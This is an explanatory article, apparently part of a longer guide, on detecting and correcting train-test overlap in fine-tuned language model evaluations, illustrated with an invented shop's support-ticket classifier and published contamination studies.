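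The shop can set its own threshold by pairing each test ticket with the ten most similar training tickets and sorting the resulting 10,000 pairs by similarity. A member of staff then reads 20 pairs from each band of scores to see where duplicates stop appearing. Comparing all the tickets takes only 2 million calculations (2,000 × 1,000), which a laptop does in moments. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 GB of text.

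### Judging the closest pairs

A person or a language model then reads the closest pairs. The shop could use this prompt:

```
Ticket A: [training ticket]
Ticket B: [test ticket]

Reply with one of these:
SAME MESSAGE if B repeats A, apart from details such as
names, dates, spelling or wording.
SAME PROBLEM if two different messages describe the same
kind of problem.
DIFFERENT otherwise.
```

The middle option keeps the judge from labeling every pair of refund requests as copies. The shop removes the first group and keeps the second.

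Judges miss some duplicates and accept some pairs that aren't duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs that set the same task. It did worse when the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, missing 30% of these pairs for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 17% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

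That last figure matters because most of the pairs in a search are not duplicates. Suppose 300 of the shop's 10,000 pairs are real copies, and the judge finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 285 real copies and 485 other pairs, so only 37% of the flagged pairs are copies, and a second check is worth the effort. Spiesberger and colleagues used a stronger model to recheck every flagged pair. The shop's staff could read all 770 flagged pairs in about two hours.

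The shop should also test its search for overlap. It can copy ten test tickets into a spare version of the training file, add ten that a colleague has reworded, and count how many the search finds. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their methods in a similar way on Primus-Reasoning, a training set that its developers had openly built from the questions of a security benchmark, CTIBench. All the methods found the overlap.

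### Repeating the check after adding synthetic data

Many teams enlarge their training sets with text written by a language model, which can bring back overlap they had removed. CodeAlpaca is a collection of about 20,000 programming instructions that an OpenAI model generated. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) in the programming test HumanEval. Those problems may well have been in the model's own training data, which nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

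Generated training data can also overlap with test data because of the examples it imitates. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built about 1.5 million new instructions by having models vary and extend existing ones. They noticed that many public collections contain questions from the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so they used embedding similarity to find and remove instructions that overlapped with the test questions.

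If the shop asks a model to write 5,000 more tickets, it should show the model only training tickets, not the full set of 3,200. It should then repeat the search for copies, shared word sequences and similar meanings on the enlarged file. It should also check the validation tickets for overlap with the training set. If they overlap, settings that help the model memorise will get better validation scores, and the shop may train for too long.

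### The shop's 200 tickets

In the invented example, each step of the search adds to the total:

| Step | Further test tickets with a near copy in training |
|---|---|
| Identical after replacing names, dates and order numbers | 85 |
| Runs of eight words covering more than half of the ticket | 80 |
| Embedding search, then a judge | 35 |
| Total | 200 |

Most of the last 35 are tickets with many typing errors or fewer than eight words, which the second step can't match. Staff trace 130 of the 200 to customers who wrote twice about the same order. The other 70 contain the complaint from the courier strike. Splitting by source would have prevented nearly all of them.

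The better fix is to split the data again by source and train new adapters. An easier one is to delete the matching training tickets and retrain. The shop has already trained its six adapters, so it also marks the 200 matching test tickets to score them separately from the other 800.

The overlap could also affect the few-shot score. Four fixed demonstrations are easy to compare with the test set by hand. But if the shop's software chose the most similar training tickets for each test ticket, it would put the near copy in the prompt with the correct label.

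### How common overlap is

Audits of public fine-tuning data have found anything from no overlap to almost the whole test set. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared ten collections with a range of benchmarks. This is a selection of their results, as percentages of each test's items:

| Training collection | Test | Exact match | Word sequences | Embeddings | Confirmed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
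| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 91.0 |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench, finding root causes | 83.1 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 74.9 |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| Tülu 2 | AlpacaEval | 4.6 | 22.7 | 50.1 | 27.0 |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 4.4 |

Open-Platypus and Primus-Reasoning had both disclosed where their problems came from, so their high figures did not reveal anything hidden. The HumanEval row is more worrying, because a developer who searched only for copies and word sequences would have reported no overlap. The researchers say the language model checked only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed figures may be too low.

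Overlap also occurs within single benchmarks and in data meant for training from scratch. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 1.6% of MATH's test problems in its training set, and of 15.4% in MathInstruct, a collection that draws on MATH. They also found rewordings of 15.9% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of StarCoder-Data, a large code dataset. In some of these searches they compared each test item only with its closest match, and they searched only part of the larger collections, so the real figures are probably higher.

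The largest search so far covers Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the model's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces test problems and for every MBPP problem. One of the training sets also contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

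The 76% depends on a broad definition of overlap. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but their solutions used the same algorithm. Only about 27% were restatements or translations. Readers who consider it ordinary learning to apply an algorithm from one problem to another will find the 76% too high.

False alarms could also raise the measured overlap, since each test problem had up to 500 candidates and one hit was enough to count the problem as duplicated. But the judge rejected every hand-labelled CodeForces pair that was unrelated or shared only a technique, though there were only 23 of each. False alarms can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. The method also doesn't find duplicates in every test. MuSR, a test based on murder mysteries, had no match above a similarity of about 0.4, and the researchers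 found no duplicates by hand.

The usual filters would have removed very few of these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Olmo team have described, along with some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Nearly all of these filters look for matching text, so the low removal rates are expected.

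### What developers report

Most evaluators can't run these checks on the model they start from, because its developer hasn't released the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Nine developers gave enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing how they measured overlap and what they found. Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who reports a score on a public test should do one or the other.

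A single percentage would still be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that a matching run of words can be a leaked question, a quotation from a news article or a stock phrase, such as the opening of many law-school admission questions. Developers also use different run lengths, and when the researchers tried to agree on one method with them, the effort did not gain wide support. The usual filters miss most semantic duplicates, so a report of no overlap means little unless the developer says what kinds of overlap the search could detect.

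Testing the finished model is no substitute for checking the data for overlap, because detection from the model alone is unreliable. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, and detection F1 ranged from 51% to 100% depending on the method, the model and the benchmark.

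The shop's tickets have never been on the web, so they are less likely than a public benchmark to be in a developer's training data. They could still end up there if the shop tests models through a hosted service that keeps prompts and trains on them, so the shop should read the provider's terms before sending any test tickets.

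## How much overlap raises a score

The shop's six adapters average 81% on the 1,000 test tickets, and 200 of those tickets have a near copy in the training file. When the shop scores the two groups separately, the adapters get 97% on the 200 and 77% on the other 800. Together they make up the reported score:

0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 77% = 81%

If a share f of the test items overlaps with the training data, and the model scores s₁ on those items and s₂ on the rest, then

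reported score − s₂ = f × (s₁ − s₂)

For the shop, that is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If only 2% of the tickets had overlapped, the same 20-point gap would have added 0.4 points.

### Correcting the score

The four points are a fair estimate only if the 200 tickets are otherwise as hard as the other 800. The original model was not trained on the shop's file, so its scores can be used to check this. With no examples, it gets 132 of the 200 right (66%) and 488 of the 800 (61%). The 200 are slightly easier, so part of the 20-point gap is not due to overlap. To measure the effect of overlap, the shop deletes the near copies from the training file, retrains, and scores the same 200 tickets again. Suppose the new adapters get 80% on them and still get 77% on the rest. The corrected score for all 1,000 tickets is then 77.6%, which means overlap had added 3.4 points.

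The same calculation works on published tests. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) examines 273 sentences in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For 53 of them, the text used to train BERT, an early language model, contained a similar sentence. BERT scored 79.2% on those 53, 69.5% on the other 220 and 71.4% overall, so overlap would account for about two points. The 9.7-point gap between the groups has a standard error of about six points because there are so few sentences. Exact copies gave no advantage. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" is just as ambiguous in the training data as in the test, while a similar sentence about Tom and Melissa that uses "she" shows who is heavy. Overlap raises a score when the training data gives away the answer, as it does in the shop's file, where every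 near copy comes with its label.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a much harsher correction. It tested four base models and counted a test item as leaked if a model wrote it out word for word, with its answer, when the prompt did not contain it. It then recalculated each model's scores with no credit for leaked items. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

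For the shop, this method would give 616 out of 1,000, or 61.6%, which is about what the model scored before any training. That is too low, because the model would have sorted many of the 200 tickets correctly anyway. The two corrections can differ widely, as they do for ERNIE on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Leaked items made up 80.1% of the test, and giving them no credit cut the score from 91.2% to 17.2%. All 17.2 points come from the other 19.9% of the problems, so ERNIE solved about 86% of those. Dropping the leaked problems instead would lower its score by about five points rather than 74.

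Giving no credit for the leaked problems assumes that the model could have solved none of them. Dropping them assumes that the leak did not help with the others, including any that the model had seen in different words and so could not recite exactly. A better estimate is the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the overlap. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tries to estimate that score without retraining. It uses test items deliberately planted in the training data to learn how memorised items behave, and tests the method on simulated tests in which 30% of the items overlap. Retraining is simpler for a model that takes as little compute to train as the shop's.

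### Training on half of a test

In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 16 epochs on reworded versions of the MMLU test, then tested it on the original questions. Its score rose from 45.3% to 88.5% when they reworded only the questions, and to 82.0% when they also reworded the answer options. On GSM8K, its score rose from 14.6% to 86.7%. The original model had five solved examples in its prompt, while the trained model had none. Examples usually help older base models, so the gain would probably have looked larger against a zero-shot baseline.

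Those models had trained on some version of every question in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training on half of a test also raises the score on the other half. If it does, dropping the overlapping items won't remove the whole effect.

They split MuSR (murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (Python exercises) in half at random. They then used LoRA to train Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both. Some of the duplicates were exact copies and some were semantic duplicates, written for the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for each training item. Each model also took a control benchmark in a related subject, on which it had not trained. These are some of the results:

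| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
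| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, reaching 87.9% on the overlapping items and 87.3% on the clean ones. An evaluator comparing these two scores would have concluded that overlap made no difference. The score on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles used as a control, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, in which the model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Similar subject matter does not explain the gain, because training on the texts that most resembled MuSR items without duplicating them left the MuSR score between 65% and 69%.

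On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, so the model had mostly memorised solutions. Semantic duplicates raised both halves by similar amounts, and raised the score on HumanEval, the programming test used as a control, by nearly 12 points. That looks like a real improvement in programming, although each of these scores has a standard error of more than three points. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised the scores on both halves, while paraphrases had almost no effect. Combining paraphrasing with two other changes to the puzzles lowered the score by more than eight points.

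### At a realistic rate

Most training sets overlap with far less than half a benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from their search of Olmo 3's training data. For a typical MBPP problem, about 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates. They then built a training set of 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. After ten epochs, each model trained on this set scored higher on the 125 unseen items than a copy trained on the clean set, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

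The rate is realistic for any single item, but duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the training set. The estimate also comes from MBPP, which has many duplicates, while the search found none for MuSR. For Olmo 3, the two versions scored about the same on unseen items after five epochs. Part of the later gap appeared because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The control benchmarks have weaknesses too, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. A model that can hardly do a test may get better at reasoning without scoring higher on it, so a flat result there is weak evidence that nothing carried over. Qwen3 8B did improve slightly on TrueDetective after training with duplicates, though. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, tests school science rather than logic. Olmo 3 had also already seen many of the "unseen"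 ZebraLogic puzzles, because of the copies in its original training data.

Some of the gains may also have come from the reasoning written by Claude. A better teacher produced larger gains, which suggests that the model was partly learning how to work through a problem. The experiments don't show how much smaller the gains would be if the duplicates came with only the answers, as the shop's tickets do.

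### What later training does to the effect

Test items often enter a model's training data early, and later training can remove their effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained a partly trained OLMo-7B on the questions from four benchmarks, four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. They then continued its normal training on other text, and 87% of the gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. A much smaller model eventually forgot even questions it had been trained on 144 times.

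The small model needed new text to fully forget the leaked questions. When it trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, its advantage on those questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions spread evenly throughout training had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end.

A score gain from overlap that has faded can also return with further training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, using models of up to 4 billion weights. By the end of the run, these models scored about the same as models trained without the copies. The researchers then trained both versions on clean problems from the two benchmarks' training sets, and the contaminated versions scored 2 to 4 points higher in almost every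 comparison.

On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a gap between two models has to be about 3 or 4 points to stand out from chance, so none of these results proves much on its own. The evidence is that the same pattern appears across models and subjects. It means that fine-tuning can bring back test answers the base model saw earlier, so overlap can raise a fine-tuned score even when the fine-tuning file contains no test data. This is a bigger worry for public benchmarks than for the shop's private tickets.

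Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. They trained very small models from scratch on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, then fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning made models that had seen fewer than 10 copies better at predicting the test solutions, and made models that had seen more copies worse. The heavily contaminated models were losing solutions they had memorised. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, so the two findings are compatible.

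A model has less time to forget test data that it sees at the end of training. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, deliberately mixed test sets into the last stage of training for their French and English models. The average score rose from 57.0% to 65.2% for the model with 8 billion weights and from 65.9% to 81.1% for the one with 24 billion. Even when test data made up 75% of the mix, scores did not reach 100%, and the researchers think the ordinary text kept the models from memorising everything. At higher proportions the models did memorise the tests, but their scores collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the format used in training. The contaminated models also wrote somewhat worse stories, as judged by another language model.

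The shop fine-tunes its model with repeated passes through the same 2,000 tickets, and no later training on new text dilutes the effect of the near copies.

### Memorisation under LoRA

Because LoRA trains so few values, it is natural to ask whether an adapter can memorise much at all. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this in bits. A model that gives a piece of text the probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it. If a model without any memory of the text would need R bits, then

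memorised bits = R − (−log₂ p)

and the result counts as zero if it is negative. A label drawn at random from four equally likely classes takes two bits. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.97, it needs only 0.04 bits, a saving of 1.96. With a real ticket, most of that saving could come from understanding the message. Tan and colleagues therefore trained on random strings of tokens, where there is nothing to understand and every bit saved must come from memory.

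On a small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers. Adapters of higher rank stored more in total and more per trained value. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that memorisation improves with rank, but that capacity is limited at any given rank. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 80 million bits, far more than the 4,000 bits in the shop's labels.

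How much of that room an adapter uses depends on what it is learning. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 addition problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, or roughly a tenth of a bit each, since it could work out the answers. It had to memorise the random two-digit codes they planted in the training data, each containing 6.6 bits of information. After three epochs, the adapter had stored an average of 5.4 bits of each code that appeared four times in the file. Longer codes needed more repetition. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once, and 18.9 when the number appeared four times.

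The same applies to tickets. The adapter doesn't need to memorize a delivery question that any reader could classify, but it might have to memorize a vague complaint that staff labelled "account" because they knew the customer's history. If the test contains a near copy of that complaint, having memorized it raises the score.

In some studies, models copy much less training text after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, but an adapter that can't recite a ticket may still remember its label. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and checked whether the text they generated copied the training data. With full fine-tuning on data that contained each document 20 times, more than half of one GPT-2 model's outputs paraphrased a training document. With LoRA, copying stayed close to zero. The adapters changed only attention layers, which store less.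 The models were also prompted with only a start marker, while in a test the prompt contains the ticket and the model has to return only one word.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive test, which tried to tell which texts had been in an adapter's training data, partly by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's. The best methods scored 0.775, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning generally leaves stronger traces of training data than pretraining does, because the dataset is smaller and the model often trains on it several times.

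The MBPP experiment gives evaluators the most direct evidence because it measured test scores. After LoRA training on exact copies of some of the problems, Olmo 3 scored 14 points higher on those than on the problems it hadn't seen.

### Inflation or learning

Researchers disagree about how to describe a gain on unseen items of the same benchmark. One view is that it inflates the score. People read a high MuSR score as evidence that a model can reason about complicated situations in general, and the score misleads them if the gain doesn't extend beyond MuSR. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test items and "benchmaxxing" for training on similar data, but it treats both as problems.

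The other view is that learning means solving new problems of a familiar kind. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a "fundamental objection" to their project. Developers may no longer want models that can handle unfamiliar tasks, and may prefer to train on every common task until few unfamiliar ones remain. The researchers accept that such models can be useful, but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test data are no longer separate in the usual way, and that covering many known tasks may not be as good as handling new ones.

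The evidence does not settle whether overlap usually improves scores on unseen items. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had test items planted in its pretraining data. The models began to memorise items after a single copy but mostly did no better on unseen items from the same tests. On WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs where a small change reverses the answer, models did worse on the twin of a memorised sentence than on sentences they had never seen. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded MATH problems or changed the numbers, even models that had memorised the test scored almost zero. But the largest of those models had only 344 million weights, and none of them could solve the problems without contamination either, so they had no mathematical ability for the extra practice to improve.

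These studies hid test items in large amounts of pretraining text, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned capable models on worked solutions. The second setup is much better suited to teaching a solution method, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

Contamination may also raise scores on tests that were not leaked. Besides the HumanEval result, Godey and colleagues found that their contaminated 8-billion-weight model improved from 39.4% to as much as 56.3% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions left out of the contaminated data. Its scores on three other held-out tests changed much less. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the effect depended on the type of later training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the advantage from leaked items appeared only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus and HumanEval,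 which had not leaked.

A more practical test is whether the gain appears on the items the score is supposed to predict. For someone choosing a model for general reasoning, a gain confined to MuSR is inflation. The shop only wants to sort its own tickets, so the refund rule is real learning, even though it would be useless to another shop. The extra marks on the near copies are inflation.

### Five hundred new tickets

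The shop collects 500 tickets that arrived after it built its training file, has staff label them, and runs the six adapters on them. The average score is 73%. That is 8 points below the reported 81%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It is also 4 points below the score on the 800 clean tickets, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so chance could explain much of it.

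If the 4 points are real, overlap is one possible cause. The search may have missed some related tickets among the 800, such as a second message from the same customer that shares only an order number with the first. Training may also have raised the score on the 800 less directly, as it did on the unseen half of MuSR. The adapter could have learned product names and common complaints from the same few months as the test, and some of these may no longer be current.

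The other explanation is that the mix of tickets has changed. Suppose the shop has just launched a lamp with an unreliable switch and is getting more fault tickets, which the adapters find hardest. Here are the old results and two invented versions of the new ones:

| Tickets sorted correctly | 800 clean old tickets | 500 new, more faults | 500 new, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 96 of 160 (60%) | 107 of 180 (59%) | 57 of 100 (57%) |
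| All others | 520 of 640 (81%) | 258 of 320 (81%) | 308 of 400 (77%) |
| Total | 77% | 73% | 73% |

In the first version, the adapters are about as good as before on each kind of ticket, and overall accuracy falls because more of the tickets are hard. The shop can check this by applying the old accuracies to the new mix: 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 81.25% = 73.6%, close to the measured 73%. In the second version, the mix is the same and the adapters do worse on both kinds, so a shift between these two kinds can't explain the drop. Tickets of the same kind can become harder, for example if customers start describing several problems in one message.

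The shop can use the original model as a second check, because the training file could not have helped it. It scored 61% on the 800 clean tickets with no examples. If it scores about 57% on the new tickets, they are harder for a model that has never seen the shop's data, and overlap isn't needed to explain the drop in the adapters' scores. If it still scores 61%, the adapters have lost an advantage that came from training.

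That lost advantage could come from overlap or from outdated habits. To separate the two, the shop can split the old tickets again by source, train new adapters on the clean training set, and test them on the same 500 tickets and on the new test set. If the new adapters score about 77% on the old tickets and 73% on the new ones, the remaining overlap contributed little to the drop. If they score about 73% on both, the original 77% was too high.

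## Comparing the three scores and reporting them

The shop's scores are 62% zero-shot, 68% few-shot and 81% after LoRA training (77% on the 800 clean tickets). Before the shop concludes that training is worth the effort, it has to check that the scores measure the right thing and that each setting was tested fairly. Published comparisons have the same problems.

### Accuracy and F1 can pick different winners

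Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ZPD-SCA*, asked models whether a Chinese text suits elementary, middle or high school students. Sixty highly ranked teachers supplied the labels, with at least 20 judging each book. The researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in all three settings. The few-shot prompt contained two examples, both from the elementary level.

| Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | LoRA |
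|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.1% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
| F1 | 0.670 | 0.761 | 0.617 |
| Share of errors that skip a level | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Lean (negative means it rates texts too easy) | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.05 |

LoRA has the best accuracy and the smallest lean, few-shot has the best F1, and zero-shot confuses elementary with high school least often.

Accuracy counts every item equally, so the commonest class has the most influence on it. F1 starts with each class separately:

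F1 of a class = 2 × (items of the class that the model got right) / (items in the class + items the model put in the class)

This is the same measure as 2PR/(P + R), written with counts. The evaluator then averages over the classes. A macro average gives every class the same weight, while a weighted average gives each class its share of the test. Suppose a small test holds 90 delivery tickets and 10 account tickets, and two invented programs sort them:

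| | Always answers "delivery" | Tries to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery tickets right (of 90) | 90 | 76 |
| Account tickets right (of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| F1, delivery | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| F1, account | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The first program is better if all misfiled tickets are equally serious, but the second is better if account tickets include reports of stolen passwords. The first program's F1 is 0.47 or 0.85 depending on the average, so an F1 score means little unless the report says which average it uses.

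That matters for the Qwen result. Some or all of the fall in F1 from 0.76 to 0.62 may come from a change of formula, rather than from LoRA improving the common class and damaging the rarer ones. At 79.9% accuracy, weighted F1 can't be lower than 0.709, the score of a model that gives every text the same label when 79.9% of the texts have that label. The reported 0.617 must therefore use some other average, probably macro. The paper's few-shot figures, however, fit a weighted average. On academic texts, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 0.987, which is what weighting gives if all those texts belong to one level. A macro average would have been about half as high. Dong and colleagues discuss the gain in accuracy but not the fall in F1.

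The few-shot gain also needs careful interpretation. The two elementary examples raised Qwen's accuracy on elementary texts by 23 points and lowered it on middle-school texts by 16. The reported changes for each level and overall fit a test in which about 61% of the texts are elementary. On such a test, always answering "elementary" would score about 61%, two points below Qwen's zero-shot score. Dong and colleagues reject the idea that the examples simply pushed models towards that label, because most models improved on the other levels. But middle-school accuracy fell for six of the ten models in their results.

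They also don't say which texts they trained the adapter on, or how they kept those texts out of the test set. The teachers judged whole books, so if passages from one book were in both the training and test sets, the adapter could have learned that book's label in training.

Accuracy and macro-F1 disagreed more clearly when Al-Maamari and colleagues trained small models to choose among seven search steps. Ministral 3B, trained to output a class directly, had the higher accuracy (78.6% against 75.8%), but Granite 4.1 3B, trained to write out the step, had the higher macro-F1 (0.654 against 0.633). The rarest step had only 17 of the 1,646 test items but counted for a seventh of the macro-F1, so a few items could have changed which model had the higher macro-F1.

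### Three published comparisons

Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on five language-understanding tasks, in languages from English and Spanish to Amharic and Marathi. They trained small models on 30, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, using the same examples in every language where the data allowed. The prompted models were larger and were given fewer than 30 examples, because no more would fit in the prompt. The small models matched or beat the prompted open models with 30 training examples, and beat GPT-3.5 with 50 to 100.

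The size of the lead varied widely by task. On intent detection (working out what a customer wants), which is close to the shop's task, training on 100 examples beat GPT-3.5 by 3.2 points in Marathi and 4.2 in Spanish. Each test had only 300 messages, so chance could explain much of that lead. On extracting details such as dates from the messages, the leads were 19.8 and 25.3 points, far too large to be due to chance. Prompted models did well on two tasks whose English originals had been part of their instruction tuning. Llama-2-7B scored exactly zero on every task, which looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a complete lack of ability.

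Newer models changed the result on intent detection. Llama-3.1-8B with examples in its prompt scored 66.6 in English, against 66.3 for the best fine-tuned model, and 61.7 against 49.7 in Spanish. It also led by a wide margin in Marathi and Turkish, and trailed only in Amharic. However, it took about 14 seconds per message, compared with 0.06 for the fine-tuned model. Razumovskaia and colleagues used LoRA only in a separate experiment on adapting a model to new languages, so their comparison is evidence about fine-tuning in general rather than LoRA specifically.

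*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui et al., ICWSM 2026) compares fine-tuning, including LoRA, with zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, step-by-step reasoning and detailed written rules. It uses ten datasets in five languages and runs each fine-tuned model five times. For the large language models, fine-tuning scored higher in 28 of 33 cases. Small encoders had the best score on six of the ten datasets.

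The few-shot results depended heavily on the number of examples. On strongly partisan news articles, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.751 with one example and 0.587 with ten. The fine-tuned model had 0.820, a lead of 7 points over the one-example prompt and 23 over the ten-example prompt. Three of the five exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, and two of those were on the datasets with the fewest training texts, 645 and 676.

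A high score can mean little when one class is rare. One of the datasets has 325 Bulgarian test tweets, of which about 3% are harmful. The fine-tuned encoder ModernBERT-large had 96.5% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.949 on them, almost exactly what a program would get by labeling every tweet harmless.

The study of multilingual judges by Zubiaga and colleagues asked whether gains from fine-tuning carry over to a different test. They trained models to score other models' answers from 1 to 5, using a large set of scored examples in English, Spanish and Basque. One test, RECON, came from the same procedure as the training data. The other, FLASK, had scores from human markers. These are the correlations with the correct scores in English, where 1 is perfect:

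| Model | RECON, zero-shot | RECON, fine-tuned | FLASK, zero-shot | FLASK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa, 8 billion weights | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa, 70 billion weights | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

On the familiar test, the fine-tuned small model beat the large model without fine-tuning. On FLASK it did far worse than that large model, and fine-tuning made the large model worse in all three languages. With each pass through the data, the large model gave the top score more often. The small model's gain on FLASK is doubtful. Its correlation with the correct scores rose, but its average squared error grew from 3.16 to 3.84, so it ranked the answers better while its scores moved further from the correct ones.

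These were full fine-tuning runs, so LoRA might do less damage. Still, the shop's closest equivalent to FLASK is its 500 new tickets, and a score on tickets from the training period can't replace a score on those.

### Giving each setting a fair chance

Comparisons often favour one setting by giving it more attention. The shop wrote one four-example prompt and ran it once, but it tried five learning rates for LoRA, with three runs at each. A fairer comparison would let every setting use the 200 validation tickets and report how many versions of each the shop tried. Zero-shot would benefit too, since rewording the instruction alone changed its score by up to 14 points. Maggini and colleagues instead favoured prompting. They refined their prompts by hand with a political scientist, but trained every model at one learning rate and adapted only attention layers, so LoRA may have scored lower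 than it could have.

Scoring the versions on different test items adds another source of error. If the shop ran the zero-shot prompt on 200 tickets and the few-shot prompt on another 200, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of nearly five points. Different items can also change how the versions rank. When Du and colleagues ranked prompts for Mistral-7B, the rankings from two samples of 50 MMLU questions had an average correlation of only 0.28. With two samples of 200, the average correlation was 0.60.

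A fair number of labels is harder to define. The few-shot prompt used 4 labels and the adapter used 2,000. To learn which method makes better use of labels, the shop should give both the same number. With only 16 training tickets, LoRA scored 66.5%, below the prompt with four examples. To choose which system to use, it should let each method use as many labels as it can, because the shop already has them.

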